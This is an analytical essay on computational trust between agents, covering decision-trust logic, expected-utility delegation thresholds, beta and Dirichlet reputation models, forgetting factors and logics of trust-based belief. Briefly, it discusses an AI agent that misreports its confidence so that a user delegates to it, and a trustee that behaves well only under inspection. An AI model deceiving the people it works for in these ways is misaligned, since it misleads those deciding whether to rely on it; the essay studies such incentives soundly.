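### Trusting for a reason

A probability of 0.8 does not record why A expects C to deliver. Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2024), in *Support + Belief = Decision Trust*, build the reason into the logic. Decision trust, in the definition they adopt, is a willingness to depend on something with relative security even though it may turn out badly. They write φ ⇝ ψ, "φ supports ψ", if ψ holds in the most likely scenarios in which φ holds. With B for belief, trust in ψ on the basis of φ is

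T_φ ψ = B(φ) ∧ B(φ ⇝ ψ).

Here ψ might be that C delivers by noon, and φ that C has a valid certificate, a good reputation and an available van. Aldini and colleagues designed the logic so that one reason can combine policy compliance, reputation and beliefs about the trustee's mind, which earlier models mostly handled separately. If A learns that C's van has broken down, it stops believing φ and loses any trust based on φ, a dependence that a threshold on a single number cannot represent.

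New information can also undermine support. In one of their examples, a customer receives a defective item from an Amazon vendor. The defect supports the conclusion that the vendor is unreliable, and it also supports the prediction that the customer will get a refund. After the refund arrives, Aldini and colleagues want the customer to have no view either way. Their model has three scenarios, all with a defective item:

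- s: a refund from an unreliable vendor
- w: no refund from an unreliable vendor
- v: a refund from a reliable vendor

They rank s above w and w above v, but do not rank s against v. Before the refund, only s has nothing ranked above it, so the customer trusts that the vendor is unreliable. The refund eliminates w, which leaves nothing ranked above either s or v, and the vendor is reliable in v.

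This is an odd way to order likelihoods. If s is more likely than w, and w is more likely than v, then s ought to be more likely than v, and the refund would change nothing. An ordinary probability threshold handles the case better. If s, w and v have probabilities of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.65, the probability that the vendor is unreliable is above the threshold before the refund, at 0.75, and below it afterwards, at 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. Aldini and colleagues leave a quantitative version of their logic to future work.

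Support also differs from high probability. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, all the scenarios are equally likely, so nothing supports the conclusion that a given ticket will lose, although it almost certainly will. Support can also favor an unlikely conclusion. If there are three scenarios, in which C is on time (probability 0.4), late because of traffic (0.3), or late because of a breakdown (0.3), then A trusts C to be on time because that is the most likely scenario, even though A thinks C will probably be late. The logic also doesn't represent stakes, so A trusts C equally with stationery and with blood. The logic is therefore better as an account of A's grounds for relying on C than as a rule for when to do so.

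### How much autonomy to grant

Besides deciding whether to rely, A can decide how much to hand over and on what terms. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for such decisions when AI agents pass tasks to one another or to people. It treats reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history of reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegator sets for the context. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall short of what a particular high-stakes task requires.

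Earlier, though, Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the other agent can do the task as intended. They thus use "trust" for both this belief and the threshold it must reach for the delegator to rely on the agent. It is better to separate the two, because the threshold can move from 0.714 to 0.833 while A's belief in C stays at 0.8.

Tomašev and colleagues describe "graduated authority", in which less trusted agents face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a strong reputation work with little interference. They give no formula for the caps, but one follows from the expected-utility rule. With p = 0.8 and G = 2, A should give C a box only if losing it would reduce A's utility by less than pG/(1 − p), which is 8. If p rises to 0.9, the cap rises to 18.

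The decision to rely depends on the task as well as the agent. A delegator needs little trust to commission a mathematical proof that it can check mechanically, but it should set strict limits on deleting a database, because nobody can undo the deletion. In high-stakes fields, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only for the duration of the task and revoke it automatically if the agent's reputation suddenly fell. They would also have the delegator skip negotiation, contracts and checks for tasks too small to justify them.

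### Is trust more than probability and stakes?

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust still matters when A knows the probability of success and what it stands to gain or lose, because the causes behind the probability matter too. Other reasons given are the truster's vulnerability, commitment, and what the truster saves by not having to monitor.

The psychologist Morton Deutsch said that we trust when we have much to lose and little to gain, and gamble when we have little to lose and much to gain. Marsh objects that the payoffs don't distinguish the two. A gambler generally knows the odds, whereas a truster depends on what someone else does. If a courier and a roulette wheel offered the same odds and payoffs, A would have no clear reason to choose differently between them. But the wheel's odds don't depend on the size of the bet, while the courier, C, may deliver cheap boxes faithfully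 and steal a valuable one. A probability of 0.8 based on cheap boxes may therefore be too high for the box on which A stands to lose 10.

The trustee may also know about the threshold. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user delegates only if success seems likely enough, and an agent that earns nothing unless the user delegates may misreport its confidence. After a report of low confidence, the user can sensibly delegate only if she thinks the agent is highly capable and she is not too sure that it is honest. If she knew it was honest, she would conclude from the report that the task was hard. A needs to know C's incentives to turn C's reports into a probability, but the expected-utility rule still applies to that probability.

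On the commitment view, trusting C involves more than assigning a probability to its success. Aldini and colleagues connect trust with using a proposition as a premise in one's reasoning, even though it might be false. If A accepts that C will deliver, it tells the clinic to call in the patients and sends the laboratory's van elsewhere. A could also assign delivery a probability of 0.8 and keep the van on standby, so accepting a premise differs from believing it to that degree. Acceptance spares A from planning for every possible failure, but the risk grows with each premise. If a plan rests on ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all of them are true is about 11 per cent. A therefore still needs probabilities and stakes to decide what to take for granted.

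Marsh cites research finding that trust in business relationships reduced the need for monitoring and sped up decisions. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats these effects as the main function of trust. The paper uses promise theory, which describes a system by what its agents promise to do. The paper distinguishes how likely an agent is to keep its promise from how often others check on it. An agent that trusts a supplier enough does not need to check on it at all.

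Suppose A can track the van and send a replacement in time to prevent three quarters of failures, but tracking reduces A's utility by 0.5. If p = 0.8 and a failure reduces utility by 5, tracking raises A's expected utility from 0.6 to 1.15. If p were 0.98, tracking would lower it from 1.86 to about 1.47. A should not track the van when p is above the break-even point of about 0.905. If p = 0.8 and a failure reduces utility by 10, A should not rely on C without tracking. With tracking, the expected utility is 0.9 and A should send the box. The benefit of not monitoring therefore follows from probability and stakes once A counts monitoring as one of its options.

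These calculations treat each delivery in isolation and ignore what A could learn from it. Marsh describes a wife who stops asking her husband to cook after he refuses once. Her trust keeps falling although she no longer tests it. A could also get stuck if it stopped using C after two late boxes, since C's record would never change. A might do better to keep giving C some stationery to deliver, where a failure would do little harm.

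## How does a track record become a degree of trust?

The expected-utility rule needs a probability that the courier C will succeed, and so far we have assumed that A has one. The beta model is the standard way to estimate it from the numbers of punctual and late deliveries. It gives a more sensible probability than the share of deliveries that were punctual, which is 100 per cent after a single punctual delivery and would lead A to hand over any box at any stakes.

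### From counts to a probability

In the model, C has a fixed success rate, p, which A does not know. Each delivery arrives on time with probability p, regardless of whether the others did. Before A has seen any deliveries, it spreads its belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Its graph is a flat line at height 1, and the area under the line between two values is the probability that p lies between them.

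If the success rate is p, the probability of seeing a particular sequence with r punctual and s late deliveries is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' theorem, A's new curve is proportional to this quantity. Dividing by the total area gives

f(p) = pʳ(1 − p)ˢ / ∫₀¹ xʳ(1 − x)ˢ dx,

which is the beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The integral equals r! s!/(r + s + 1)!. A's probability that the next delivery will be on time is the average of p over this distribution. Multiplying f(p) by p and integrating again gives

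expected success = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to A's record before taking the share of successes. With no evidence, expected success is 1/2, and after one punctual delivery it is 2/3. A's own record with C, (3, 1), gives 4/6, or 0.667, compared with a plain share of 0.75. When A stood to gain 2 and lose 5, the threshold was 0.714, so A would keep the box under the beta model.

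Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used this formula to score traders in online markets. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. They call this the most likely value of p, but it is the average; the most likely value, where the curve peaks, is 7/8. For display, they rescale the score to run from −1 to 1, so that a newcomer scores 0 and a record of (7, 1) scores 0.6. The counts can be fractions, so a half-satisfied customer can report (0.5, 0.5). The system can also give more weight to feedback on expensive transactions, so that a seller gains little from many trivial sales.

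The model is still in use. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts it to language models that negotiate with one another. Each language model keeps private counts for every counterpart.

### What the score leaves out

A record of (79, 19) also gives a score of 0.8 (80/100), so the score, like the plain share, does not show how much evidence there is. A should put the chance that C's true success rate is below 0.7 at 20 per cent after (7, 1), but at only about 1 per cent after (79, 19).

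This difference does not affect a decision about one box, because the expected utility of relying on C depends only on the average of p. It matters when A also considers later boxes. If the next box is late, expected success falls from 0.8 to 0.727 on the short record, but only to 0.792 on the long one. A trial delivery of stationery is therefore worth more to A when the record is short, since the result might change what A does next.

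The length of the record also matters when A sends several boxes at once. The probability that ten in a row all arrive on time is 0.21 on the short record and 0.12 on the long one. The short record gives the higher probability because it leaves a fair chance that C is excellent, in which case all ten will probably be punctual. It also leaves a fair chance that C is poor, in which case several will be late. An agent that needs all ten on time should therefore prefer a courier with the short record, while an agent that can tolerate one or two late boxes but not five should prefer one with the long record.

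Audun Jøsang's opinions record how much the truster knows. An opinion divides a total weight of 1 into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The beta reputation system converts evidence into an opinion as follows:

- b = r/(r + s + 2)
- d = s/(r + s + 2)
- u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The record (7, 1) becomes (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and (79, 19) becomes (0.79, 0.19, 0.02). Certainty, 1 − u, is 0.8 for the short record and 0.98 for the long one. Expected success, b + u/2, is 0.8 for both, so the score can still be computed from the opinion. An opinion also separates distrust from having no view. The opinion about a complete stranger is (0, 0, 1), while the opinion about a courier that was late all 98 times is (0, 0.98, 0.02).

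The conversion can be reversed using r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u. This is convenient when agents exchange reports, because reports are easier to discount when they are expressed as opinions and easier to combine when they are expressed as counts.

The 2 in these formulas comes from the uniform prior. In the general version, the prior has a weight W and a base rate a, which is the probability of success that A would assume without any evidence. The beta distribution has parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, and expected success is b + au. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying people's trust in AI systems, uses this version. It sets a person's base rate at 0.35, 0.55 or 0.75 according to a questionnaire, then counts how often the person accepts or rejects what the system offers.

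Some designers want a single number that reflects the amount of evidence. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the Wilson bound, the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, for high-stakes decisions.

The bound is 0.53 for (7, 1) and 0.72 for (79, 19). With a threshold of 0.714, A would use the courier with the long record and refuse the other. This is more cautious than the expected-utility rule, which accepts both couriers because each scores 0.8. The stakes don't justify the extra caution, since the threshold already reflects them. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) keeps the two quantities separate. It classifies a robot as good or bad only when it has enough evidence and enough confidence in the verdict. Until then, the robot remains "suspect".

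### More than two outcomes

The beta model counts a late box and a lost box alike as failures, but A may care a great deal about the difference. In *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, Jøsang and Haller extend the model to any number of outcomes by replacing the beta distribution with the Dirichlet. If there are k possible outcomes and A has seen outcome i in Rᵢ of n observations, the expected probability of outcome i is (Rᵢ + 2aᵢ)/(n + 2), where the base rate aᵢ is 1/k unless A has reason to choose another value.

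In one example, two services are rated on a five-level scale. One has ten "average" ratings, and the other has five ratings at the bottom of the scale and five at the top. Both have a mean score of 0.5. In the Dirichlet version, the first service has a 0.87 probability of being rated "average" next time, and the second has a 0.45 probability of each extreme.

The prior weight stays at 2 however many outcomes there are. A uniform prior over 100 outcomes would need a weight of 100, and after seeing the same outcome 100 times in a row, A would give it a probability of only about one half.

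With the default base rates, the probability of a punctual delivery depends on how A classifies C's failures. Suppose C delivered six boxes on time, one late and one not at all. If A treats these as three outcomes, the probability is (6 + 2/3)/10, or 0.667. If A combines both failures into "not on time", leaving two outcomes, it is 7/10. A can avoid the discrepancy by giving "on time" a base rate of 1/2 and splitting the other half between the two kinds of failure.

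### Is conflicting evidence a kind of ignorance?

In Jøsang's mapping, uncertainty depends only on how many deliveries A has seen. Four punctual deliveries leave A exactly as certain as two punctual and two late ones. Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, think this is a mistake, and define certainty from the shape of the beta curve instead:

c = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(p) − 1| dp.

A truster who knows nothing has a flat curve at height 1. Evidence raises the curve over some values of p and lowers it over others, and certainty measures how far it has moved from flat. The total area under the curve stays at 1, so the area gained above the flat line equals the area lost below it, and the factor of one half avoids counting the same shift twice. If A learned only that C's success rate was at least 0.5, the curve would be 0 below that point and 2 above it, and certainty would be 0.5. If A learned that the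 rate was between 0.5 and 0.6, certainty would be 0.9. In both cases, certainty is the share of possible values that A has ruled out.

For four observations, the definitions compare as follows:

| Certainty after four deliveries | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Singh | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Jøsang's 1998 mapping, n/(n + 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Jøsang and Ismail, n/(n + 2) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

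Wang and Singh prove that certainty rises with the amount of evidence when the proportions are fixed, and falls as the evidence becomes more evenly split when the amount is fixed. They give a certainty of 0.46 for 5 positive and 5 negative outcomes, and 0.70 for 50 of each. The second figure seems to be an error, since the integral comes to about 0.76 and their graph for 100 outcomes never goes below 0.75.

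The argument against lowering certainty when a record is mixed is that such a record can be very informative. If C was on time for 50 deliveries out of 100, A has good evidence that C is erratic. An agent that took the lower certainty to mean "not enough data" might keep testing a courier it should have dropped.

However, Wang and Singh are right that the same number of deliveries fixes the success rate less precisely when the rate is near one half. The standard deviation of A's beta distribution is 0.14 after (4, 0) and 0.19 after (2, 2). Under their definition, about eighteen evenly split deliveries provide as much certainty as four punctual ones. Certainty still approaches 1 for an erratic courier if A watches for long enough, so conflicting evidence does not amount to permanent ignorance.

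Much of the disagreement comes from using "certainty" both for how precisely A knows C's success rate and for how predictable C's next delivery is. After 500 punctual deliveries out of 1,000, A knows the rate almost exactly but can only guess whether the next box will be on time. Neither definition is meant to measure predictability, which A can judge by how close expected success is to 0 or 1.

Under Wang and Singh's definition, new evidence can also reduce certainty. Ten late deliveries give a certainty of 0.72, and ten punctual ones after them lower it to about 0.56. Wang and Singh find this intuitive, because conflicting evidence can shake one's beliefs. But a truster who saw ten late deliveries followed by ten punctual ones would probably conclude that C had improved. The record would also be (10, 10) if late and punctual deliveries had alternated, so any definition of certainty based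 only on the counts gives both cases the same value.

Wang and Singh also tested their definition on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, predicting each rating from the ones before it. For one seller, their average error was 0.388, against 0.473 for a simple average and 0.557 for Jøsang's mapping, and the three methods ranked in the same order for the other four. The result is hard to interpret because they used belief, b, as the prediction, and belief leaves out the share of uncertainty that ought to count towards success. Their definition gives a lower belief than Jøsang's for any record, so it should do worse on sellers with mostly high ratings. Their explanation, that Jøsang ignores conflict, does not account for why it did better.

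### Forgetting old evidence

If C replaces its vans, its old record is a poor guide to its future deliveries. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both counts by a forgetting factor, λ, before adding each new outcome. With λ = 1, A weighs all past deliveries equally, and with λ = 0 it counts only the last one.

In one of their simulations, an agent behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times. Without forgetting, its expected success is 0.96 halfway through and still 0.5 at the end, despite 25 failures in a row. With λ = 0.9, expected success is 0.91 halfway through, drops below 0.5 after seven failures and ends at 0.14.

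Discounting older deliveries limits how high the score can go. If C is always on time, its count of successes approaches 1 + λ + λ² + …, or 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 this is 10, so expected success can never exceed 11/12, or about 0.917. Even after a thousand on-time deliveries, A would not use C for a box on which it stood to lose more than eleven times what it stood to gain. With λ = 0.7, the ceiling is about 0.81. For the same reason, uncertainty cannot fall below 2/12 when λ = 0.9.

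Designers also have to decide whether evidence should fade when no new evidence arrives. In Jøsang and Ismail's scheme, it fades only when new feedback arrives. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, it fades after every round of negotiation, with or without new evidence. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* halves the distance between an agent's score and 0.5 every 30 days, so a score of 0.8 falls to 0.65 after an idle month. Fading over time makes sense for programs, since C's owners may update it when A isn't observing it.

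ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, asked when forgetting helps. They represented the trustee by a hidden Markov model with several internal states, each with its own success rate. The trustee moves between states at random with fixed probabilities, and the truster sees the outcomes but not the states. From this model, they derived an exact formula for the long-run average squared difference between the trustee's true probability of success and the estimate from the beta model with forgetting.

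Their main example has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. At each step the trustee stays in its current state with some probability, which they call its stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three. With a stability of 0.9, the formula gives an error of 0.109 as λ approaches 1, 0.060 at λ = 0.9, and 0.036 at the best value, which is near 0.6. Forgetting clearly helps here. But with λ = 0.6 the estimate cannot exceed 0.78, while a trustee in its best state has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding next time.

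With a stability of 0.4, forgetting raises the error from about 0.006 as λ approaches 1 to 0.011 at λ = 0.9, because the trustee changes so often that its recent behavior does little to predict what it will do next. A should also keep everything if the trustee never changes. Forgetting therefore helps when the trustee changes occasionally, and the best λ depends on how often. ElSalamouny and colleagues mention a suggestion to set λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the trustee stays the same, but they know of no method for estimating m.

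### Learning how much to forget

*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) has the truster calculate the factor as new evidence arrives. It treats A's past record like a witness whose predictions about C can be tested. When new deliveries come in, A checks how accurately the record predicted them and updates a separate pair of counts for its "trust in history". The share of successes in that pair becomes the weight of the old record.

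To measure accuracy, they take the beta distribution from the old record and compute the typical distance (the root mean square) between p and the success rate that A has now observed. Accuracy is 1 minus this distance. They multiply the update by the certainty of the old record and of the new one, so that a prediction based on two deliveries, or checked against two, has little effect. (Their printed algorithm appears to swap the updates for accurate and inaccurate predictions, but the text makes the intention clear.)

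Suppose A's record with C is (40, 10), and 25 of the next 50 deliveries are late. Trust in history starts at (0.9, 0.1). From the old record, A expected about 0.79 but observed 0.5, so accuracy is 0.71 and the weight of the old record becomes 0.84. If the new deliveries had matched the old ones, accuracy would have been 0.94 and the weight 0.91. A first surprise, even a large one, therefore reduces the weight modestly, and only repeated failures of prediction reduce it much further.

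Wang and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of simulated agent. For an agent with a fixed 90 per cent chance of good service, it predicted better than any fixed factor. For agents whose behavior drifted, or that turned bad halfway through, fixed factors that discarded most of the past also predicted very accurately, though they left the truster with little certainty. Every method failed on an agent that switched between good and bad service every two steps, with errors of around 0.5. Wang and colleagues' example of such an agent is a restaurant with experienced waiters at dinner and novices at lunch. A customer who kept separate records for lunch and dinner could easily predict the service, so this truster needs a better description of the context, which changing the rate of forgetting cannot provide.

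On the ratings of five Amazon sellers, the method's average error was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the error of 0.35 from the best fixed factor, 0.82. But A would not have known in advance to choose 0.82. Certainty also stays low for an agent whose past behavior keeps failing to predict its present behavior, which is a useful warning.

### What the model assumes

Counting outcomes makes sense only if the tasks are comparable. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. Giving more weight to expensive transactions would not have exposed them if they had never made an expensive sale before.

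One remedy is to keep separate records. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* does this for each subject area, so an agent with an excellent record in coding starts at 0.5 in medicine. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) divides the records more finely. For agents that pool their reports of the objects around them, it keeps a separate record for each combination of agent and object, so a long history of true reports about other objects cannot outweigh a false report about this one. The drawback is that each record is shorter, so A more often has little evidence to judge by.

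The model also assumes that outcomes are independent once the success rate is fixed. If one traffic jam delays four of C's vans, A counts four failures even though they share a single cause, and becomes both too pessimistic about C and too certain of its estimate. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* limits this error by letting each round of negotiation contribute at most one unit of evidence, however much happens in it.

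Stability is a strong assumption even when the model forgets old evidence, because forgetting allows for a trustee that changes over time but not for one that changes in response to the truster. Wang and Singh say they have in mind agents of a more or less fixed type, such as an airline whose service depends on its aircraft and staff training. A courier that is punctual only under inspection has no single value of p, so A would have to test hypotheses about how the courier's program works.

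A newcomer has no counts, so its score depends entirely on the prior. The uniform prior gives every stranger a score of 0.5, which is too low if most couriers in town are punctual 90 per cent of the time. Jøsang and Haller suggest using the average score of the whole community as the base rate. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* starts each new record from the agent's general trust score and gives this prior an adjustable weight. The weight matters as much as the base rate. If A starts with a base rate of 0.9 and C's first five boxes are all late, expected success falls to 0.26 with a prior weight of 2, but only to 0.6 with a weight of 10. With the higher weight, A might keep using C for stationery for some time.

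A generous prior also gives agents with poor records a reason to start again under a new name. A courier with a record of (3, 9) has an expected success of 0.29 under the uniform prior. Registering again under a new name would raise it to 0.5, or to 0.9 in a town that gives newcomers the community average of 0.9. A low base rate would remove the temptation, but honest newcomers would also start with low trust. Jøsang and Ismail assume that some form of authentication prevents agents from changing their identity.

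## When should an agent believe what a source says?

Before A can add B's report about C's deliveries to its own record, it has to decide whether to believe the report. Logicians have built systems for such decisions. Most treat belief as all or nothing. They also drop the requirement of a goal, since A can believe B about matters that make no difference to A.

### From being told to believing

Much of this work starts from a logic that Churn-Jung Liau set out in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003). It has three operators:

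- Bᵢφ: agent i believes φ.
- Iᵢⱼφ: agent i has received the information φ from agent j.
- Tᵢⱼφ: agent i trusts agent j's judgement on whether φ is true.

The central axiom connects them:

(BᵢIᵢⱼφ ∧ Tᵢⱼφ) → Bᵢφ.

If agent i believes that agent j has told it a statement φ, and i trusts j on φ, then i believes φ. This axiom requires i to believe that the message came from j, but doesn't require that it did, so a convincing forgery has the same effect as a real message.

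An agent can trust a source without believing that the source is sincere (says only what it believes) or competent (believes only what is true). Liau's optional axiom, "cautious trust", adds both beliefs. Leturc and Bonnet study trust in sincerity alone, which lets the truster conclude that the source believes what it said, but not that the statement is true.

### Why trust need not extend to consequences

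In Liau's logic, an agent that believes a statement also believes everything that follows from it, but an agent that trusts a source on a statement need not trust the source on everything that follows from it. Suppose B has a camera at the clinic door, and A trusts B on the statement "C's van reached the clinic". That statement entails a weaker one, "C's van reached the clinic or the depot". If B reports only the weaker statement, the camera probably did not see the van, and B may be repeating a rumour about the depot, so A has no reason to trust B on the weaker statement. If B reports the stronger statement, A believes it and therefore believes the weaker one too.

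Extending trust to consequences also conflicts with symmetric trust, another of Liau's optional axioms, under which anyone who trusts a source on φ also trusts it on not-φ. Symmetric trust suits the camera, which can show either that the van came or that it did not. But if A adopts both rules and trusts B on even one statement, A must trust B on everything. That statement entails every logical truth, so A trusts B on those. By symmetry, A also trusts B on contradictions, and a contradiction entails everything. *A Logical Analysis of an Information Filtering Architecture* (Li, van der Torre and Yu, 2026) proves a version of this result.

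Liau also rejected the rule that an agent who trusts a source on each of two statements also trusts it on their conjunction, because the two might contradict each other. Li and colleagues show that this rule does not change what an agent ends up believing. In their system, an agent accepts whatever follows from the statements that it has heard, directly or by implication, and on which it trusts the source. If B tells A that "the van came and the samples were cold" and A trusts B on each half, A accepts each half and therefore the whole.

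Their system also allows conditional trust. In their example, the public trusts an epidemiologist on vaccination unconditionally, but on the economics of lockdowns only given the information that the epidemiologist has also published on this in peer-reviewed economics journals. However, under the definition, the audience only has to hear this information, not believe it. The epidemiologist could announce the publications, and an audience that did not believe the announcement would still believe the epidemiologist's claims about lockdowns. Requiring the audience to believe the condition first would be safer.

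### Trusting data

Jiang, Naumov and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, consider trust in data, such as news feeds and instrument readings, instead of trust in speakers. Their belief operator depends on two sets of data: X, whose values the agent knows, and T, which it trusts. Let B(X, T, φ) mean that φ is true in every possible world where

- the data in X, and any data already made public, have their actual values, and
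- all the data in T are trustworthy, meaning roughly that they reflect how things are in that world.

If T is empty, the second condition drops out and B(X, T, φ) amounts to knowledge.

Their example is a hoax from 23 April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce that two explosions in the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within two minutes the S&P 500 index fell by 0.95 per cent, which one trader blamed on programs that monitor the news. The model has three worlds. In the first, nothing has happened and the agency tweets about a wedding. In the second, the actual world, nothing has happened but the tweet is about explosions. In the third, there are explosions and the agency tweets about them.

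Before the tweet appears, a program that trusts the agency rules out only the second world, so it does not expect the economy to decline. The announcement then rules out the wedding world, where the tweet has different content. Only the world with real explosions is left, and the program starts to sell. The program learns the tweet's content from the announcement, but not whether the tweet is trustworthy. The standard logic of public announcements cannot represent the hoax in this way, because it allows only true announcements.

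The two most important axioms are Trust and Commutativity. Under the Trust axiom, anyone who trusts T believes that every belief based on trust in T is true. This is a strong requirement because it rules out thinking "I trust this thermometer, but it may be wrong today". Under the Commutativity axiom, an agent that knows X will believe φ after Y is announced exactly when an agent that already knew both X and Y would believe, before the announcement, that φ will hold after it. The hackers knew the tweet in advance, so they could use this kind of reasoning to work out what the trading programs would come to believe.

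### When trusted sources disagree

*A logic of trust-based beliefs* (Jiang and Naumov, 2024) illustrates an earlier version of the logic with two thermometers, either of which may be broken. Suppose C's van has one thermometer and the box of samples has another. Each reads "cold" or "warm", and we can count a reading as trustworthy when it is correct.

A trusts both thermometers but has seen only the one in the van, which reads "cold". In every world where both are trustworthy and the van thermometer reads "cold", the samples are cold and the box thermometer also reads "cold". A therefore believes that the box thermometer reads "cold" without having looked at it.

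In fact it is "warm". Two kinds of world fit both readings: the samples are cold and the box's thermometer is wrong, or the samples are warm and the van's is wrong. What A now believes depends on which thermometers it trusts:

| Trusted thermometers | Worlds left | A's belief about the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both kinds | No view |
| The van's only | Samples cold | They are cold |
| The box's only | Samples warm | They are warm |
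| Both | None | Every statement, including contradictions |

The last row follows because when no worlds remain, any statement is trivially true in all of them. A program using this logic should check for this case and then change what it trusts. Jiang and colleagues deliberately do not say how, since they want to separate what an agent should trust from what it should believe given that trust.

In Liau's logic, beliefs have to be consistent, so an agent that knows it has heard φ from one source and not-φ from another cannot trust both on those statements. The logic also does not determine which source to drop. If A uses probabilities, it might not have to drop one. For example, the van's thermometer might read cold and be right 90 per cent of the time, while the box's reads warm and is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and cold and warm were equally likely at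 the start, the probability that the samples are cold is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

### Expertise

Sometimes an agent should accept only part of a report. Singleton (2021), in *A Logic of Expertise*, gives the example of an economist who says that vaccination will help the economy recover and that the vaccine can cause health problems. The economist is an expert on the first claim but not on the second. In the example, the first claim is true and the second is false.

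There are four possible states, depending on whether r and p are true. The economist can tell whether r is true, but not whether p is. The report "r and p" picks out one state, which is not the actual one. If we widen the report to include the state that the economist cannot tell apart from it, we get the two states where r is true, including the actual one. Singleton calls such a report "sound". A listener who assumes the report is sound can infer r but should draw no conclusion about p, and so gets a true belief from a false report.

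A source is an expert on a statement if it can tell the states where the statement is true from those where it is false. An expert on r is therefore also an expert on not-r, just as in symmetric trust. But an expert on r need not be an expert on "r or p", even though r entails it. The economist cannot tell apart the two states where r is false, and "r or p" is true in only one of them. If the economist reports only "r or p", widening the report gives all four states and the listener learns nothing. B's report about the clinic or the depot follows the same pattern.

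Singleton also proves that a report is sound exactly when the source does not know it to be false. A source can therefore make a false but sound report out of ignorance, but not by knowingly lying. The listener needs some other way to judge whether the source is lying, because expertise belongs to the source, while trust is the listener's attitude towards it.

### From trusting knowledge to trusting action

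A truster can use the same idea to record its view of a source, by grouping the states it does not trust the source to tell apart. In *A Logical Approach to Promoting Trust over Knowledge to Trust over Action*, Hunter uses such groupings to decide when one agent should let another choose an action. In Hunter's example, Alice has to clean up after Betty eats a snack, and does not trust Betty to tell yogurt from candy. Whether Alice should let Betty choose between eating with a spoon or with her fingers depends on the snack and on whether Betty minds a mess.

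Suppose C can deliver a box in a refrigerated van or a cheaper ordinary one. Both A and C want the contents to arrive intact and, apart from that, to spend as little as possible. A knows that the box contains blood. If A does not trust C to tell blood from stationery, it should not leave the choice to C, which might take the blood for stationery and use the ordinary van. A could solve this by labelling the box. A label would not help if C could recognise the contents but cared only about saving money. A therefore needs to consider both what C can distinguish and what C prefers.

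Hunter's formal definition is too strict when the truster is uncertain. It requires the trustee's preferred actions to be among the truster's best in every state the truster considers possible. Suppose the box is sealed, and C knows what is in it but A does not. A should be glad to let C choose. But the refrigerated van is best if the box contains blood and the ordinary van is best if it contains stationery, so neither choice meets the definition. This result also contradicts Hunter's first proposition, that an exact match between the two agents' preferences over actions is sufficient. The definition should compare C's choice in each state with what is best for A in that state.

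### Trust in an agent or in a communication

Most models treat trust as a relation between agents, sometimes concerning a particular task or statement. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed instead that trust is a second-order property, meaning a property of a relation. When B sends A a report, the communication is a first-order relation between them, and A's trust is a property of that communication. Taddeo and Giuseppe Primiero later formalised the idea in a logic that separates content the receiver has verified from content it has received but not verified, and only the unverified content requires trust.

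Primiero and Kosolosky build on this proposal. They represent a complete communication as a goal, to establish that some content is valid, and supporting data, such as the content's source or a procedure for checking it. Their distinction between honest mistakes and lies therefore applies to individual messages. For example, a bank server might ask a client to re-enter a birth date that is missing a digit, but treat a PIN from the wrong generator as an attack. A model that stores only whether the server trusts the client cannot represent the difference between doubting one message and doubting all of them.

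Liau's logic can represent some of this difference, because an agent can trust a source on one statement and not on another. But it cannot distinguish two communications of the same statement. For example, A might accept "the van arrived at 11.50" if B attaches the camera footage, but not if B attaches nothing. One could add the footage to Liau's logic as part of the statement, or to the system of Li and colleagues as a condition, so the choice between the two conceptions is partly one of notation. The second-order view has the advantage that the designer must specify what should accompany a message.

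The second-order view also has a drawback. Under Primiero and Kosolosky's definitions, a receiver can judge a source untrustworthy only with respect to a particular communication, so A cannot distrust a notorious liar who has not yet said anything. They suggest that agents that remember earlier communications could avoid this problem.

### What a logic adds to a probability, and what it omits

The logics can represent which of B's statements A should accept, which a single score for B does not show. They can also represent that a belief depends on a particular source. If A discovers that the van's thermometer is broken, it removes that thermometer from the trusted set and recomputes its beliefs. Jiang and colleagues give an algorithm that evaluates any formula of their logic in a given finite model in polynomial time.

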